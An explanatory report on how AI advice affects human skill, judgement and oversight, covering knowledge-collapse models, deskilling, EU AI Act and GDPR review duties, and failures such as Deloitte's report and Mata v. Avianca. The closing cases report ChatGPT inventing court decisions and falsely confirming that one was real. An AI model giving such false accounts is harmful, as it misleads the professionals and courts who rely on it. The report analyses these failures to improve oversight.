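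Next uncertainty = 1 ÷ (X + what people's work adds) + change in the world

Suppose X is 4, people's work adds 4, and change in the world adds 0.125 to uncertainty. The next uncertainty is 1/(4 + 4) + 0.125, or 0.25, so X, which is its inverse, stays at 4. If AI advice halves people's effort, their work adds only 2. Uncertainty then rises to 1/(4 + 2) + 0.125, or about 0.29, and X falls to about 3.4. If effort stayed at that level, X would level off at about 3.1. But effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge, so people reduce it further and X keeps falling.

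In some conditions, a community's general knowledge falls towards zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Workers then have excellent advice about each case but lack the general knowledge needed to use it. If the AI is accurate enough, this can happen no matter how much knowledge the community had at the start. A moderately accurate AI can therefore be better for people in the long run than a very accurate one. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes a policy that would follow from this: a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild knowledge, then a permanent cap on its accuracy.

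That is a drastic policy to base on a model that nobody has tested against data. Knowledge can get stuck at zero only if effort responds very strongly to its rewards, so that when little general knowledge is left, a 1% fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by more than 4%. The basic model also assumes that the AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where data produced by AI stops knowledge from falling to zero.

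Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each group of workers makes its choice and disappears, so no older workers remain to teach the young. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the main results about stability. Experienced advisers do pass on what they know, but only while the bank employs people who learned the trade before the AI arrived.

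Unlike the workers in the model, a bank can also pay an adviser to investigate and write up what she learns. It has a reason to, since it benefits when her discoveries help other advisers. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. A bank could improve sharing without limiting its AI, for example by giving advisers time to write notes on the trades they know best.

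### When colleagues become alike

If five advisers on a loan committee were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time, because one or two mistakes would not change the result. If they all followed an AI that is right 80% of the time, each adviser would improve by ten percentage points, but the committee would be right only 80% of the time, because all five would make the same mistakes.

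Fügener and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), using image-classification experiments done before AI chatbots were widely used. AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, and people lost some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI advice performed much worse than groups without it. Giving different people different advice reduced the problem.

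The loss would be smaller in most banks than in the example. Advisers who read the same accounts and had the same training already share many mistakes, so a committee has less variety to lose. Most loans are also handled by one adviser, without a vote. But a bank with hundreds of advisers can still suffer when they all make the same mistake. When advisers each misjudge a few firms for their own reasons, the bad loans are spread across many trades, but if the AI underestimates the risk of restaurants, every branch will lend too much to restaurants at the same time.

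*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that replacing several specialised AI systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with a single general one makes people's learning worse on at least one subject. A bank that replaced separate systems for farms, shops and manufacturers with one for all of them would need to check each group separately, because an average improvement could hide a loss in one of them.

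An employer sometimes wants greater agreement. If two advisers give identical firms different answers because one is in a bad mood, the bank gains by removing the difference. But it should try to keep disagreements that come from different evidence or experience. For large loans, it could have a second adviser assess the file without seeing the AI's rating or the first adviser's view.

### What a loss of skill would cost

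Suppose AI advice raises an adviser's accuracy by 5 percentage points on files where it is available. On files where she has to work without it, perhaps because the system is down or can't rate that kind of firm, her accuracy is 6 points lower than it would have been had she never used it. The net gain per hundred files, measured in ordinary mistakes avoided, is:

Net gain = 5 × share of files with AI − 6 × share without AI × relative cost of a mistake without AI

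| Share of files without AI | Mistakes cost the same | Mistakes without AI cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| 10% | +3.9 | −1.5 |
| 20% | +2.8 | −8.0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −27.5 |

If all mistakes cost the same, the bank loses overall only when more than 45% of files are unaided (5 ÷ 11). If a mistake on an unaided file costs ten times as much, that threshold falls to about 8% (5 ÷ 65). The costs could differ this much if the files the AI can't rate are the largest and most unusual loans. The bank would not see the problem in the average accuracy of all advisers, because a small overdraft and a loan for a new factory have equal weight in that average.

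Both inputs are assumptions, and the loss of skill is less certain. The assumed loss of 6 points comes from the drop in detection rates in the Polish study, but the Norwegian study found no clear loss. If the loss were 2 points, with the same tenfold cost, the limit would be 20%.

The 5-point gain already includes the harm from bad advice, so files where the AI is available but wrong do not belong in the unaided share. But the gain may shrink over the years if the adviser becomes worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A bank that measured the gain only once, when its staff had just learned to use the system, would miss the decline.

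### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods without AI, in routine work or in simulations, and measure performance with and without AI separately. No study has yet tested whether such practice preserves skill in professionals who use AI.

The trade-off example can show when practice without AI would be worth trying. Suppose that advisers have to handle 5% of files without AI, and that mistakes on those files cost ten times as much as mistakes on ordinary files. Suppose also that the bank makes them handle another 5%, all ordinary files, without AI for practice, giving up the AI's benefit on those files. To break even, the practice would have to restore only 1 of the 6 lost points. If all mistakes cost the same, it would have to restore 5.5 of them, so the bank would probably do better to skip the practice.

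The Polish study gives reason to doubt that unaided work alone preserves skill. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, far more than any bank would schedule for practice. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, that unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors may have needed feedback on what they missed, which ordinary colonoscopies don't provide.

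An adviser could get that feedback by judging some closed loan files without the AI. Two files a week, at 25 minutes each, would take her 50 minutes, and over the years the results would show whether her unaided accuracy was declining.

### Rotation

With rotation, a few advisers at a time would work without the AI for a month or so. This would keep some people in practice and let the bank regularly compare aided and unaided decisions, especially if it chose the advisers and their files at random. But if one adviser in ten is off the AI, the other nine will be out of practice when the system fails, each having relied on it for up to nine months. Nobody has measured how quickly this kind of judgement fades.

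If the AI improves accuracy, rotation also gives those advisers' clients less accurate advice for a month. A bank could limit the harm by having a colleague check the advisers' decisions against the AI's ratings before anything reaches the client. Rotation makes most sense for work that must continue when the AI fails, such as deciding on urgent credit for existing clients. For rarer tasks, the bank could keep a small group of specialists who always work without the AI and can teach the others.

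### Protected training for juniors

Experienced advisers can lose skills by relying on AI, and juniors who start with it may never acquire those skills. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks reduce long-run growth, because novices no longer pick up unwritten knowledge by working with experts. A firm that automates these tasks saves money immediately, but the shortage of experienced people appears years later and may affect other employers.

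In the same exchange of letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainee doctors will learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps, so they propose regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether they are right. The less experienced doctors in Norway improved with AI but kept little or none of the improvement, while Orzeszko's trainees and the call-centre staff seem to have kept more.

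This evidence doesn't justify keeping juniors away from AI altogether, because they might learn from it and their clients would get worse advice without it. A bank could have new advisers judge some files alone, discuss them with a senior colleague, and only then see the AI's rating and reasons. This takes the most time in the first months, when juniors are already slow and need their work checked.

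The bank could also test whether the protection works by randomly assigning half of its new advisers to use the AI on every file from the start and the other half to work mostly without it for their first six months. After one year and again after two, both groups would judge the same closed files, some without the AI and some with a wrong rating from it.

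## Legal duties of human review and cases where it failed

Two EU laws determine much of what a person who makes the final decision must be able to do. The AI Act requires employers to appoint capable people to oversee certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Both laws depend on people's independent judgement, which automated help may weaken.

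### The AI Act and automation bias

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that selects job applicants or assesses individuals' creditworthiness. The credit category would normally exclude ratings of limited companies, so the Act would cover AI used for a bank's personal loans but not for most of its business loans.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. According to the article, this matters most when the AI gives recommendations for decisions that people make.

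The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the employer a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026, has the same wording. An employer would struggle to meet this standard if it appointed a junior who had never assessed a loan, or one whose manager reversed all her overrides. But neither article specifies how much time a reviewer needs per case or what share of the AI's mistakes she should catch.

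People can also know about a bias and fail to resist it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their computer aid was fallible but still followed two thirds of its wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the awareness rule is aimed at suppliers, although the workplace is partly responsible for the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control how many files the bank requires its adviser to finish that day.

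The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This rule does not apply to loans or job applications.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons. A system already in use when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit rating system in 2027 and does not significantly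 change its design could avoid the oversight rules for years.

The same amendments weakened employers' more general duty to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Employers now need only take measures to support that understanding. The change may have little effect on over-reliance, since a 20-hour course didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice.

### When a score counts as the decision

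Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

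In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain her score, it described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

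The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, which met the third. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit.

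The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would have left the woman with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment concerned a score from an outside agency and depended on how strongly lenders drew on it, so it does not mean that every AI-assisted loan decision counts as automated. The score's influence is hard to establish from the results alone, because staff who refuse almost every applicant with a low score may have followed the score or reached the same decisions independently.

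If a bank produces the rating itself, it has to show that a person makes a real decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. An adviser who approves a rating every 20 seconds would probably fail that test even if she had an override button.

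A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still under negotiation when the AI Act's new dates took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the supervision of investment firms in the EU, published a statement on AI in retail investment services that covers banks using AI to help advise clients. ESMA listed over-reliance by both firms and clients among the risks, and recommended staff training, testing and records of how the firm uses AI. It also said that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and that the firm must still act in the client's best interest. Under this guidance, an adviser's signature doesn't excuse a bank for unsuitable advice.

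### The objection to human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expected of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required, such as noticing when the algorithm was wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it.

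He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly proposes that human oversight under the AI Act be tested, and not relied on where it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. Its researcher Johannes Walter complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

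Elish's objection is about blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing blame to protect the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts stressed the operators' errors over the design of the systems they were struggling with. If the bank gives the loan adviser 20 minutes for a file that needs an hour and she misses the AI's mistake, she could be blamed because she signed the letter.

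The AI Act and ESMA both partly address Elish's concern. The Act requires the employer to ensure that the adviser has competence, authority and support, and ESMA holds management responsible. But fear of blame inside the bank can still distort the adviser's decisions, even if the law would have protected her.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from human resources and half from banking. The study was far larger than the experiments with bankers or analysts.

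The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay of a loan that had tripled in value. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose had added up more sets or repaid more.

The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" one. Only the generic AI used gender and nationality, and its advice strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

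Participants gave the AI's advice little weight. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Participants without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias, while those who used the generic AI were biased against women, despite the warning and their weak reliance on the advice. Participants with the generic AI also discriminated against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

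Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The low rate at which participants followed the AI fits algorithm aversion. The absence of automation bias is less certain, because participants who mostly ignored the AI may still have accepted its advice too readily when it counted against women. The researchers also write that people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred. But their own analysis shows that personal preferences affected choices just as much without AI, so the fair AI didn't increase the effect of those preferences.

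The Commission's public summaries emphasise different parts of these findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Both are accurate, but someone who reads only one might draw the wrong conclusion about whether people follow AI too much or too little.

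The experiment may underestimate how well human review would work under the AI Act. Participants could override the AI and were warned about it, but nobody made them responsible for preventing discrimination, and their pay depended only on performance. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer could provide that guidance, but it is unknown whether it would work. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

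### The case for keeping human review

This evidence doesn't show that people should leave these decisions to the AI. The discriminatory AI would have discriminated more if it had decided alone, since participants followed it so little. Some reviewers also have information that the AI lacks, like the Allegheny County hotline staff who had heard the call, or loan officers who have met the owner. The Berlin research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly for ambiguous cases.

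A second reason, which has little to do with average accuracy, is that someone refused a loan or a job may want a person to hear her explanation, correct a wrong fact and take responsibility for the answer. Article 22 protects this interest by letting people contest some automated decisions. Reviewing decisions after a complaint may also be easier to do well than reviewing every file, because the reviewer starts with a specific objection and often has new information. An adviser who checks every file has no such guidance on where to look.

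Under Green's proposal, an employer could keep people involved but could not count their presence as a safeguard until it had tested them. A bank could test its advisers using closed loan files and planted errors. If they caught few of the errors, the bank would have to change their workload or the AI, or find another safeguard, before telling clients or regulators that a person checks each decision.

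### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Case reports show how human review fails, but they don't show how often. The cases below became public because anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist. A poor judgement about a loan can't be checked that way, and nobody counts the reports and court filings in which a reviewer caught the mistake in time.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review reported that academics suspected AI had been used in the report. The Department of Finance's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report dated 4 July 2025*, a letter later released to the public, records a discussion of the article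 on 25 August.

The errors included references to works that do not exist and, according to the Associated Press, an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report dealt with whether a government system followed the law. After a meeting on 5 September, the department complained in a letter (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework*) that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the work, and said it had expected the highest level of quality assurance.

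DEWR then published a corrected version, and its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* reports that the new version disclosed Deloitte's use of a set of tools based on GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

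Deloitte was responsible for the report and gave up part of its fee. Nobody who signed off the report had opened every source and compared it with the sentence that cited it. The department could also have caught the problem by checking a sample. If 14 of a report's 140 references were false, someone who looked up 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 14. Checking 20 references at three minutes each would take an hour.

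This would not have tested the report's conclusions. A recommendation can be right despite a false reference, and a report with perfect references can still rest on a poor choice of method, as the analysts' trial with Anthropic's agent showed. But a client who finds an invented source has good reason to doubt that anyone checked the rest of the report.

### Invented cases in court

American lawyers have been making a similar mistake since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger injured by a serving cart sued an airline in New York. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without having read any of the decisions it cited.

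The airline's lawyers replied in March 2023 that they couldn't find some of the decisions. The judge then ordered copies, and the two lawyers submitted extracts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its reply was yes. An independent check would have required a different source, such as a legal database.

In June 2023, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check what they filed and for standing by the false cases after others questioned them, though he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The firm arranged training on AI for its lawyers.

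Some judges responded by requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered such a rule but decided against it in 2024. Lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

In February 2026, that court sanctioned a lawyer under the existing rules in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had used AI to draft much of a brief and had not properly verified it, and it contained invented quotations. The court fined her $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank about what happened. It also rejected ignorance of the risk as an excuse, although Schwartz could still say in 2023 that he hadn't known a chatbot could invent a case.

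Elish's description of people who take the blame for a system they can't control fits these lawyers badly, because they chose the tool, could have checked its output in minutes and had a professional duty to do so. LoDuca's position is closer to that of many advisers. He signed work that a colleague had prepared with AI, trusted the colleague and had no routine that required him to check the sources. A firm could require whoever signs a document to open each source it cites, or to name the person who did.
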